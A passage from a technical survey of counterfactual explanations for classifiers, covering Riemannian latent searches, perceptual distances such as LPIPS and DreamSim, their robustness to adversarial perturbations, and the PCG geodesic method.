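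The correction can therefore undo the protection that the plain step provides. For a normalizing flow, it undoes that protection completely. The flow's Jacobian is square and invertible, so $P$ is the identity matrix and a small corrected step is the same as a step in pixel space.

*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves in general that a metric-corrected latent step equals gradient descent on the data manifold, up to errors of second order in the step size. It also proposes estimating the manifold's tangent space from the singular values, since directions with very small singular values lead off the data and the others approximately span the tangent space. One could therefore discard the weak directions before applying the correction, which in the example would leave only the mouth. The choice of cutoff matters a great deal, because a weak direction may also correspond to a real but subtle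 feature, such as a thin earring. A plain latent step tends to neglect the earring and change something larger.

### A metric that includes the generator's uncertainty

To avoid the problem, the metric needs some record of where the data are. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, take it from the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which outputs a mean image $\mu(z)$ and a noise level $\sigma(z)$ for every value. A decoded sample is

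$$g_\varepsilon(z)=\mu(z)+\sigma(z)\odot\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The Jacobian of a sample depends on the noise. When one averages its pullback metric over the noise, the mixed terms cancel because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero, and the result is

$$M(z)=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma .$$

The first term is the pullback metric of the mean image. The second is large where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. Pegios and colleagues build $\sigma$ so that it stays small near the codes of the training data and grows rapidly away from them. A step out of the region around those codes is therefore very long under this metric.

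Suppose the uncertainty $\sigma$ rises steeply along the second direction and raises that direction's entry in the metric by 100, to 100.01. The corrected code step is then $(0.01,\,0.001)$, and the mean image moves by $(0.1,\,0.0001)$. The mouth again changes a thousand times as much as the pattern. Close to the training codes, however, $\sigma$ is nearly flat and the second term adds little. The metric therefore keeps the search from leaving the data, but it does less to limit movement along weak directions near the training codes.

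The search uses steps of fixed length:

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell .$$

The update divides $r$ by its length, so the metric affects the direction of each step but not its size. Pegios and colleagues call the method RSGD, for Riemannian stochastic gradient descent.

Their variant RSGD-C replaces pixel distance with distance between the final-layer features of the classifier under study. With $G_X=J_h^\top J_h$ for those features, the metric becomes approximately

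$$\widehat M(z)=J_\mu^\top G_X J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top G_X J_\sigma .$$

The metric is meant to make distances small where the classifier's answer is stable and large near the decision boundary, which should make the path smoother. But it can only reflect differences that the classifier detects. If one feature adds together signals from the mouth and the faint pattern, two changes that raise this feature equally count as equally large, whether or not a person can see them.

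### What the tests on tables show

Pegios and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a three-dimensional toy problem, in which the data lie on a wavy surface with a hole in the middle. The plain latent search went through the hole, both in a variational autoencoder and in a normalizing flow, while RSGD and RSGD-C went around it. A flow has particular trouble with holes because it reshapes a Gaussian distribution by continuous, reversible steps, which can lower the density in a region but cannot create a hole there.

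The main experiments used two tabular datasets about people. Adult has 13 features and a label for whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and Give Me Some Credit has 10 features and concerns financial distress. The autoencoder encoded each person as five numbers. All methods took steps of the same length, with the features scaled from 0 to 1. Only the second row of the table adds a REVISE-style distance term to the loss.

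| After 100 steps | Adult: distance to nearest real record | Adult: squared distance to original | Adult: flip rate | Credit: distance to nearest real record | Credit: squared distance to original | Credit: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain latent steps | 0.33 | 2.58 | 99% | 0.026 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Plain steps with distance term | 0.13 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.025 | 0.47 | 97% |
| RSGD | 0.06 | 0.79 | 96% | 0.021 | 0.55 | 92% |
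| RSGD-C | 0.07 | 0.73 | 95% | 0.020 | 0.49 | 90% |

(The paper labels the distance to the original as L2. Some of its averages are smaller than the average largest change in a single feature, which is possible only if the distances are squared.)

On Adult, both Riemannian methods stayed much closer to real records. Part of the gap to the original comes from the fixed number of steps, because the plain search crossed the boundary sooner and then kept moving past it. After 50 steps it had flipped 99% of the cases, while RSGD had flipped only 70%. Pegios and colleagues therefore also compared the first counterfactual to reach each confidence level, and their methods kept the advantage on Adult.

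The results are weaker on the credit data. Pegios and colleagues argue that their metric makes a distance term unnecessary, but plain steps with such a term flipped more labels and ended closer to the originals than either Riemannian method did without one. The Riemannian methods still ended slightly closer to real records. At equal confidence, RSGD-C moved further from the original than RSGD did, so using the classifier's features brought no clear benefit.

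None of these data are images. Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they use to estimate uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces, and they suggest ensembles of decoders for larger problems. A GAN has no built-in $\sigma(z)$, so it needs a separate estimate of uncertainty. Without one, only the pullback of pixels or features remains.

The amount of computation also grows. Inverting the metric is trivial for five code numbers and manageable for the 512 of StyleGAN, a family of GANs that makes sharp, high-resolution pictures. Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian. For 512 code numbers and a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it has 1.6 billion entries, or 6.4 gigabytes in single precision, and the search needs a new one at every step. An iterative solver can avoid storing it, but each iteration requires further passes through the generator.

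Very small singular values make the inverse unstable, and a common remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of the metric. The size of that constant affects the explanation. In the example without the uncertainty term, adding 1 changes the image step from $(0.1,\,1)$ to about $(0.099,\,0.0099)$, so the mouth dominates instead of the pattern. A very large constant brings back the plain latent step. Anyone who reports such counterfactuals should therefore state the constant.

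### What "off the manifold" can mean here

Dombrowski and colleagues argue that a latent search stays near the data manifold, but Zaher and colleagues report that the same kind of search with StyleGAN2 often does not. In their examples, a face became unnaturally long with distortions under the chin, an animal's eyes no longer lined up, and a leaf grew a pointed protrusion. They describe the REVISE results they show as off-manifold adversarial examples, because the pixel distance kept the images close to the originals without a meaningful change. RSGD and RSGD-C often produced realistic adversarial examples, and when they did change the content, they could also change pose and structure.

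Zaher and colleagues define the data manifold as the set of all images that the generator can produce, so a latent search cannot leave it. Their complaint that these images are "off-manifold" makes sense only if the term refers to the real data. The search may have reached latent codes that correspond to few real images, or the generator may make flawed images even from ordinary codes.

With some generators, the length of the code helps to show whether a strange image comes from a rare code or a flaw in the generator. The 128 numbers in a BigGAN code follow a standard normal distribution in training, so nearly all codes have a length between 9 and 13.5. A code of length 20 is outside the range the generator was trained on. StyleGAN rescales each code to a fixed length before using it, and all directions are equally likely in training. A strange face from StyleGAN is therefore more likely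 to come from a flaw in the generator than from a rare code.

A generator trained on real data can still produce an impossible counterfactual, and this flaw is easier to see in a table of credit data than in an image. In one REVISE counterfactual from Joshi and colleagues, a customer's highest bill of the last six months was about 1,549, but the most recent bill was about 2,060. No real customer can have this record, because the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest adding constraints on the data themselves to fix it.

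Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in what the researchers tested. The theorem for GANs assumes that the generator covers all the data, and nobody has shown this for StyleGAN2. The main experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues used flows, which reconstruct every image exactly. They also tested a StyleGAN at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but shrank its images to 64 by 64 before classifying them. The classifier therefore cannot respond to fine patterns that the shrinking removes, which prevents one way of producing adversarial examples. Those patterns also play no part in explaining the classifier's output.

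Zaher and colleagues chose their pictures to illustrate the weaknesses of rival methods; their quantitative comparison belongs with the geodesic method they propose. They describe the metrics they used for RSGD and RSGD-C as pullbacks from pixels and from the classifier's final layer. If the uncertainty term was absent, the test provides little evidence about the full method of Pegios and colleagues. The pictures still show that a good generator and a small loss are not enough. Diffusion models search differently but have to meet the same requirement.

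### How a failed search looks

Four kinds of failure are common, and each suggests a different cause.

- The label changes but a viewer sees no difference from the reconstruction. A powerful generator can produce faint patterns too, and a strong pixel distance term encourages them. Lowering the weight of that term may help, and a second classifier can show whether the change fools only one model.
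- The person's identity, the pose or the background changes along with the intended feature. In a plain latent step, directions with large singular values receive a large multiplier, so a slight preference of the classifier for one pose can turn the whole head. The viewer may then overestimate how much the pose matters. Stopping at the first change of label limits the drift, as does a distance term on the code.
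- The image contains artefacts, such as misaligned eyes or smeared skin. The classifier may have responded to the artefact and not to the feature beside it. One can paste the suspicious region back from the reconstruction and see whether the label survives.
- The reconstruction is poor before any edit. With a GAN trained on faces, Dombrowski and colleagues found that an arm in front of a face was not reproduced properly, and that highly structured backgrounds changed.

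Poor reconstruction can also make a distance term useless. When Joshi and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10 in tests on credit data, the average distance between the original record and the counterfactual stayed at about 3,607. At the smallest setting, the latent code had moved by only 0.007 on average. Most of the distance probably came from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which no choice of $\lambda$ could remove. Measuring the distance from $g(e(x_0))$ instead of $x_0$ would separate the change made by the search from the reconstruction error.

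## Choosing a perceptual distance

A counterfactual search needs a distance that captures visible changes in content and doesn't reward invisible noise. The REVISE examples of Zaher and colleagues showed that pixel distance fails at this even with a good generator. A perceptual distance compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, and is meant to match human judgments of similarity.

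### A shifted texture and a blurred one

If an image consists of alternating black (0) and white (1) vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Each value changes by 1, the largest change possible, yet the pattern of stripes is still the same.

Suppose we instead blur the original slightly, replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each horizontal neighbour's. Every pixel becomes 0.5, so the stripes disappear and the image is uniformly grey. Each value has changed by 0.5, so under both L1 and L2 the grey image is half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are.

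Ordinary textures behave similarly. If neighbouring pixels vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift causes a root-mean-square change of $1.41\sigma$ and the blur causes one of $0.61\sigma$.

People hardly notice a one-pixel shift. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 participants pairs of 256 by 256 pixel photographs and warned them that one might be shifted. Participants called the pair identical in 80.7% of responses when the shift was one pixel, and in 93.3% when there was no shift.

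The choice of distance matters when a counterfactual has to redraw a texture. If a search turns a cat into a dog, the new hairs won't fall on the same pixels as the old ones. Pixel distance penalizes this displacement much more than it penalizes smoothing the fur.

### How LPIPS compares two images

The most widely used perceptual distance is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through a network trained for another task, usually image classification. At each layer $l$, the network produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of activations at each position, one per channel. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, which gives $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for one image and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ for the other, and then computes

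$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2 .$$

The weights $w_l$ determine how much each channel counts. The formula squares the weighted differences, averages them over positions and sums over the layers. Because the formula squares lengths, the resulting distance does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, splitting a straight change in feature space into two equal steps halves the total distance. Taking the square root of each distance before adding them along a path avoids this problem.

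Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. They distorted patches of 64 by 64 pixels in two ways each and asked people which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, spatial warping and artefacts from 96 small neural networks. The full dataset, BAPPS, holds 484,000 judgments and includes the outputs of real image-processing algorithms. The standard version of LPIPS keeps the network fixed and learns only the channel weights, 1,152 of them for the classifier AlexNet.

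An algorithm's score is the average share of people who agree with its choice, so random guessing scores 50% on average. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 63.2% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 64.3% |
| Trained AlexNet, all channels weighted equally | 68.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% |

The random network in the second row has the same kind of architecture but is untrained. Most of the improvement over pixel distance comes from features the network learned for classification, and the human judgments add about one point. Adjusting the whole network to the judgments improved agreement on the distortions used in training, but gave slightly lower agreement on the real algorithms than adjusting only the channel weights.

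LPIPS only partly solves the problem of shifts. Ghildyal and Liu took two distorted versions of an image, shifted both, and checked whether the distance still ranked the same one closer to the original. A one-pixel shift reversed the ranking in 3.6% of cases for L2 and 2.8% for LPIPS. For a three-pixel shift, the figures were 10.8% and 3.8%. Their version of LPIPS adds filters that smooth the activations before the network reduces their resolution, which lowered the rates to 0.6% for one pixel and 1.5% for three. PIM, a distance from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), is similarly tolerant of shifts and learns from neighbouring video frames instead of human judgments.

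### DreamSim and changes of content

The people who judged the BAPPS patches compared distortions. A counterfactual needs a different kind of comparison, such as whether a dog with a longer muzzle is closer to the original than a dog with folded ears. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that LPIPS and similar distances capture colours and textures but miss layout, pose and content.

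DreamSim is a perceptual distance trained on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments of image similarity. NIGHTS contains 20,000 sets of three related images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each set, people chose which of two variations was closer to the third image. The variations differ in features such as pose, viewpoint, number of objects and foreground colour. DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks: one version of DINO, which learns from images alone, and two of CLIP, which learns from images with captions. It then measures the angle between the joined vectors of two images. After fine-tuning, DreamSim predicted 96.2% of the judgments in the NIGHTS test set.

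That figure is not comparable with the 69.8% for LPIPS, because Fu and colleagues kept only image sets on which people agree. DreamSim also responds most to foreground objects, so a search may be able to change the background without increasing the distance much.

Newer comparisons favour DreamSim on unattacked images. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) blurred images by increasing amounts. DreamSim's similarity score fell gradually, while LPIPS's dropped sharply after minimal blur and then hardly changed. In a counterfactual search, a distance that levels off like this penalises a large change little more than a moderate one. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), DreamSim was the perceptual distance, of three tested, that most consistently rated two crops of the same texture as closer than a real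 crop and a generated one.

### Two ways to attack a distance

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) state in *E-LPIPS* that a distance should be large when people see a large difference between two images and small when the images look similar to them. They show that LPIPS can fail both requirements.

Their first attack moved a photograph towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked completely different from the original. With VGG, another classification network, as the backbone, their pixel L2 distance from the original was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. The second attack increased the LPIPS distance while keeping the pixel change small. Nearly invisible changes produced LPIPS distances that averaged 3.1 times the typical distance between two different photographs.

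The first failure is harmful when LPIPS serves as the distance term, because a counterfactual search can make large changes that LPIPS barely penalizes. The second makes LPIPS unreliable as a score of closeness, but it can help when LPIPS is the distance term, because LPIPS then heavily penalizes some invisible noise.

Kettunen and colleagues also measured how unevenly LPIPS responds to small changes in different directions. For small changes, LPIPS is approximately a quadratic form $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, like the distances used earlier for a linear classifier. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ was about 112 million times the smallest. For a linear classifier, the change that reaches the nearest counterfactual points along $G^{-1}w$. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ amplifies the directions with the smallest eigenvalues most, so the search favours the changes to which LPIPS responds least.

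Their repair, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the result over many transformations, such as shifts, flips, swapped colour channels, and changes of brightness and scale. E-LPIPS also compares more layers, including the pixels, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations. Under the first attack, images ended up 3 times as far away as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times, and the eigenvalue ratio fell to about 26,000. Agreement with people stayed at 69.2%. A search needs only one random transformation per step, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 for a precise measurement.

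However, E-LPIPS was less tolerant of shifts than LPIPS in Ghildyal and Liu's test. A one-pixel shift reversed 5.8% of its rankings, twice as many as for LPIPS. One likely reason is that E-LPIPS always moves both images together, so it never averages over a shift between them.

### Adversarial training and a guarantee

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) used adversarial training instead. They first showed that changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, about 13 grey levels, raised the LPIPS distance of nearly every test photograph above 0.5, which earlier work had treated as the point where people notice a difference.

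R-LPIPS learns its channel weights on perturbed patches. When an attack could change each pixel of one distorted patch by up to 8/255, agreement on the network-made distortions fell from 83.5% to 68.4% for LPIPS, and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS. The improvement is limited because training adjusts only the channel weights and a small network that turns distances into judgments. It can reduce the influence of fragile AlexNet channels but not make the channels themselves robust.

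DreamSim also needs to be made more robust to adversarial perturbations. *LipSim* (2023) attacked it with perturbations of limited L2 length. On NIGHTS, DreamSim's agreement with human judgments fell from 96.2% to 46.3% when the limit was 0.5, and to 0.9% when it was 2. A perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each colour value by only 1.3 grey levels.

LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one whose output $f(x)$ can never move further than its input, as measured by L2. Every output also has length 1, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. For a perturbation $\delta$ of the first image,

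$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|=|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle|\le\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The inequality holds because $f(x_2)$ has length 1 and $f$ cannot increase the length of $\delta$. It guarantees that a tiny perturbation cannot cause a large jump in distance, but it guarantees little for larger perturbations because this distance never exceeds 2. It also doesn't prevent the first kind of failure, since a network that gave every image the same output would satisfy the inequality even though the distance between any two images would be zero.

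The guarantee reduces accuracy. LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of the unaltered NIGHTS images, about ten points less than DreamSim. After an attack of length 2, it still agreed with them on 72.2%.

### Robust CLIP encoders

The strongest results in the latest of these comparisons come from making the network's own features robust. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with an existing method called FARE. It minimizes

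$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same output as the original encoder gave the clean image. The distance is then $\sqrt{1-\cos}$ of the angle between two outputs. FARE needs no labels.

The table shows how often each distance picked the image that people chose. The attacks perturb only the reference image, by up to 4/255 per pixel value in the L∞ columns and by an L2 length of 3 in the other column. CLIP here uses ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture.

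| Distance | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L∞ attack | NIGHTS, L2 attack | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
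| Robust CLIP, also tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it improved agreement with people even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. In the BAPPS column, however, even the best distance scores well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two versions in a BAPPS comparison are often similar, so a small perturbation can more easily reverse their order.

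Tuning on NIGHTS can make a distance worse at other tasks. Croce and colleagues used the distances to classify images as safe or unsafe from their nearest labelled neighbours. Robust CLIP recognised 88.6% of unperturbed safe images before tuning and 78.4% after, which suggests that the tuned version had specialised in the NIGHTS comparisons. The untuned encoder may be the better choice for images unlike those in NIGHTS.

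In a separate experiment that bears more directly on counterfactual search, Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed its pixels until the encoder's output matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was noise, so an image without recognisable content can be very close to a photograph under this distance. With robust CLIP, the content of the photograph reappeared. This suggests that robust features are less prone to the first kind of failure, in which very different images receive a small distance.

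When the distance penalty is measured in robust features, a search over pixels can add faint noise while barely increasing the penalty. The search therefore needs a generator or another constraint to keep such noise out of the image.

### An adversarial perturbation inside a perceptual ball

The opposite approach makes the classifier's own sensitivity expensive. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, search over pixels but penalize changes in the activations of the classifier they want to explain. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so that it is negative once the label has changed. They minimize

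$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l\in L}\big\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. In the main experiments $T=-2$, $\lambda'=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=1$. For suitable weights, this is equivalent to keeping the image inside a ball in feature space, which they call the perceptual ball. The method has no target class, because any other label will do.

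The argument for the feature penalty is based on the depth of the network. Each layer can amplify a change, and the factors multiply, so a perturbation that grows by a factor of 1.5 at each of 16 layers ends up 657 times as large. An ordinary attack can change the label with a very small change in pixels by following directions that the network amplifies. The feature penalty applies to the amplified change, so these directions lose their advantage.

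A small linear example shows the effect. Suppose a hidden layer leaves one image direction unchanged and amplifies another by 100, and the score is the sum of the two resulting features. The score's gradient in the image is then $(1,100)$. The smallest change in pixel L2 that raises the score by 1 is about $(0.0001,\,0.01)$, almost entirely along the amplified direction. The smallest change in feature L2 is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which corresponds to $(0.5,\,0.005)$ in the image. This image change is about 50 times as large as the first and mostly along the direction that the network does not amplify.

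Elliott and colleagues turned the perturbations into heat maps by blurring the size of the change at each pixel. They drew a box around the strongest region and counted an error if the box overlapped too little with the labelled object. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the feature penalty reduced the error rate from 46% to 43%. Multiplying the map by the classifier's gradient reduced it to 41%, compared with 44% for the best competing method. They had chosen the penalized layers using the first 1,000 photographs, so the result may slightly overstate this small lead.

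Another test measured how often the highest point of the heat map lay on the right object. The penalty increased the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, while the best competing method reached 88.0%. The evidence supports the claim that the penalty moves the perturbation onto the object, but not the claim that it always locates objects better than other heat maps.

The perturbations remained invisible. A viewer learns where the classifier is sensitive but not what would have to change, so the result is closer to a heat map than a counterfactual explanation. Elliott and colleagues attribute the invisibility to the number of pixels, since many tiny changes can still add up when the penalty limits their amplification. Adding a feature penalty to a pixel search is therefore not enough to produce a readable image.

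### What each distance makes cheap

The choice depends on which changes the search should be able to make at low cost, and on what else constrains the image.

| Distance | Makes cheap | Ignores | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L1 | Extreme changes to a few pixels | Whether the changed pixels form a meaningful pattern | Aligned images |
| Pixel L2 | Faint changes to many pixels, slight blur | Structure, and the difference between a moved texture and a new one | Aligned images |
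| Standard features (LPIPS, DreamSim) | Small shifts of a texture, and changes to which the network barely responds | Differences that its training did not require it to represent | A network suited to the images, and protection against attacks on the distance |
| Robust features (robust CLIP) | Invisible noise and very faint detail | Weak patterns, even if the classifier uses them | An adversarially trained network, and a generator or similar constraint |
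| The explained classifier's own features | Changes that the chosen layers hardly register, even visible ones | Whatever the classifier has discarded by those layers | Access to its layers, and a separate network to judge the result |

The last row uses a separate network because measuring distance with the classifier being explained would be circular. If that classifier ignores the background, the distance computed from its late layers will be close to zero for two images that differ only in their backgrounds. The viewer may then mistake a changed background for part of the explanation.

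The choice of distance can also reverse a comparison between methods. Zaher and colleagues measured how far five methods' counterfactuals were from the original animal photographs. REVISE, which minimizes a pixel distance, had the smallest pixel L2 distance, at 0.73. But it ranked fourth, at 2.70, when distance was measured in the features of a separate robust network. Two methods with about twice its pixel distance scored 1.75 and 1.85 on that measure.

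### Leaves and tissue

A network trained on ImageNet learns the differences that separate categories of everyday photographs. That training does not specifically require it to represent the difference between a harmless blemish on a leaf and an early sign of disease, or between two shapes of cell nucleus. If such images produce nearly the same activations, a distance computed from those activations will be tiny even when the change is decisive. The distance may also be too large for an irrelevant change, such as a difference in the dye that two hospitals use to stain tissue.

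The calibration of LPIPS adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights to patches of ordinary photographs, and about half of the AlexNet weights became zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer, which responds to simple edges and colours. Some of the discarded channels may register fine changes in tissue.

Robust training can remove sensitivity to meaningful changes as well as to noise. The FARE objective trains the encoder to ignore any change of up to 4/255 per pixel value, whether it is random noise or a coherent pattern. A faint lesion that darkens a patch of leaf by three grey levels falls within that limit. A smaller training radius may therefore be necessary for subtle medical or botanical signs.

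Zaher and colleagues applied their robust features to leaves as well as animals and faces, and the distances separated the methods similarly. But these distances are measured between network features, so they cannot show whether a plant pathologist would agree.

A small test can show whether a distance suits the domain before anyone runs a search. It uses several dozen images from the domain, each with two altered copies. One copy has an irrelevant change, such as a slight shift or different lighting, and the other has a small change that matters to a specialist. Specialists choose the copy closer in content to the original, and the test measures how often that copy is also closer under the distance. If the results often differ, one can fit new channel weights to such judgments, as Zhang and colleagues did for photographs, or train the encoder further on images from the domain. FARE could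 make that encoder robust using unlabelled scans, although Croce and colleagues fine-tuned theirs only on ImageNet.

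## Following a geodesic under a robust perceptual metric

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG) measures distance in the features of a robust network and searches only among images that a generator can make. Zaher and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 as a way to explain ordinary, non-robust classifiers. PCG moves a chain of latent codes that runs from the original image to the counterfactual, whereas earlier latent searches move a single code. It tries to make this chain a geodesic, a locally shortest path under its metric.

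### The metric and the energy of a path

The metric uses a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained adversarially on ImageNet against perturbations of L2 length up to 3. Zaher and colleagues take its activations $h_k$ at five depths, after the first convolutional block and after each of the four residual stages, and define

$$G_R(x)=\sum_k w_k\,J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{N_k}.$$

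$J_{h_k}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ with respect to the pixels, and $N_k$ is the number of activations in that layer. For a 224 by 224 image, the first residual stage has 802,816 activations and the last has 100,352. The weights turn each layer's sum of squared changes into an average, so a layer does not dominate just because it is large. They do not correct for layers with larger activation values, so printing each layer's contribution before a long run is worthwhile.

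Pulling this metric back through the generator $g$ gives $G_Z=J_g^\top G_R\,J_g$ on the space of codes. A path $\gamma(t)$ through that space, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, then has the energy

$$E=\frac12\int_0^1\gamma'(t)^\top G_Z\,\gamma'(t)\,dt .$$

The program never has to build these matrices. It represents the path by $T+1$ codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, decodes each one, passes the images through the robust network and compares neighbours:

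$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2 .$$

Backpropagation through this expression gives the Jacobians. Zaher and colleagues also replace the robust network's ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, with Softplus, a smooth version, so that the metric varies smoothly.

A path has low energy only if it is short and evenly spaced. Two steps of lengths 1 and 3 in feature space have an energy of $1+9=10$, while two steps of length 2 cover the same distance with an energy of 8. If the shortest path between two images has length $D$, the lowest possible energy with two steps is $D^2/2$. Adding a classification loss for the last image therefore gives Wachter's objective again, with half the squared geodesic distance as the distance term.

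### The search, step by step

1. Encode the original image as $z_0$. Choose a real image that the classifier assigns to the target class, encode it as $z_T$, and space the other codes evenly on the straight line between them.
2. In phase 1, keep both ends fixed and take 200 gradient steps on the energy, with a learning rate of 0.001. Only the codes in between move.
3. In phase 2, release $z_T$ and take 300 more steps at the same learning rate on
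$$E+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z_T)),t\big),$$
where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $t$ now stands for the target class. $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps, which brings it to 0.3125 for the last 50.
4. Every 50 steps of phase 2, re-anchor the path. Among the codes whose images have the target label, make the one closest to the original the new $z_T$, and discard everything beyond it.
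5. Insert midpoints between neighbouring codes and resample the path to $T+1$ codes. Then continue phase 2.

The counterfactual is the final $g(z_T)$. Suppose $T=10$ and re-anchoring picks the code with index 5. Six codes remain, and adding the five midpoints between them brings the path back to eleven codes. If re-anchoring picks index 6, seven codes and six midpoints make thirteen, so the program has to resample.

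The printed pseudocode leaves out the weights $w_k$. Without them, the energy of a 224 by 224 image would be at least 100,000 times larger, and the classification loss would have almost no influence under the published schedule. The pseudocode also has no rule for a path on which no image has the target label. An implementation can store the last endpoint that had the target label and return to it. Every run with a correctly classified starting example would then succeed by construction, so a high flip rate would be weak evidence of image quality. It is also worth checking that the classifier still gives the target label to the starting example after encoding and decoding.

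### Distances from the original

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with REVISE, latent descent without a distance term, and the two Riemannian methods RSGD and RSGD-C. The table shows the average distances between animal photographs from AFHQ and their counterfactuals, using a StyleGAN2 generator. The units differ between columns.

| Method | Pixel L1 | Pixel L2 | Standard features | Robust features |
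|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| Plain latent descent | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Measured in robust features, PCG's counterfactuals are less than a fifth as far from the originals as those of the next best method. The gap is even wider for faces (0.22 against 2.11) and leaves (0.20 against 2.03). Results with a StyleGAN3 generator are nearly the same on animals and faces. In the features of a standard network, PCG leads by only 18% on the animals, and in pixel L2 distance it trails REVISE.

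Each of these two methods has the smallest value for the kind of distance it minimises. Zaher and colleagues reduced the circularity of this comparison by scoring with a different robust network, an Inception-V3. But both robust networks were trained adversarially on ImageNet, so they are likely to be insensitive to similar patterns. The two feature distances are also linear approximations, which multiply the whole difference between the images by the network's Jacobian at the original. This is accurate for small changes but may not be for large ones, such as turning a cat into a dog.

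### The weight, the starting example and the cost

The schedule for $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Zaher and colleagues ran phase 2 on AFHQ with fixed weights and with schedules that multiply the weight by five every 50 steps. They measured how often the endpoint, which starts in the target class, was still in that class at the end.

| $\lambda$ | Kept the target class | LPIPS to original | R-LPIPS to original |
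|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.0001 | 37% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 68% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Fixed at 1 | 81% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Fixed at 4 | 87% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Growing from 0.0001 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Growing from 0.01 | 97% | 0.51 | 0.47 |

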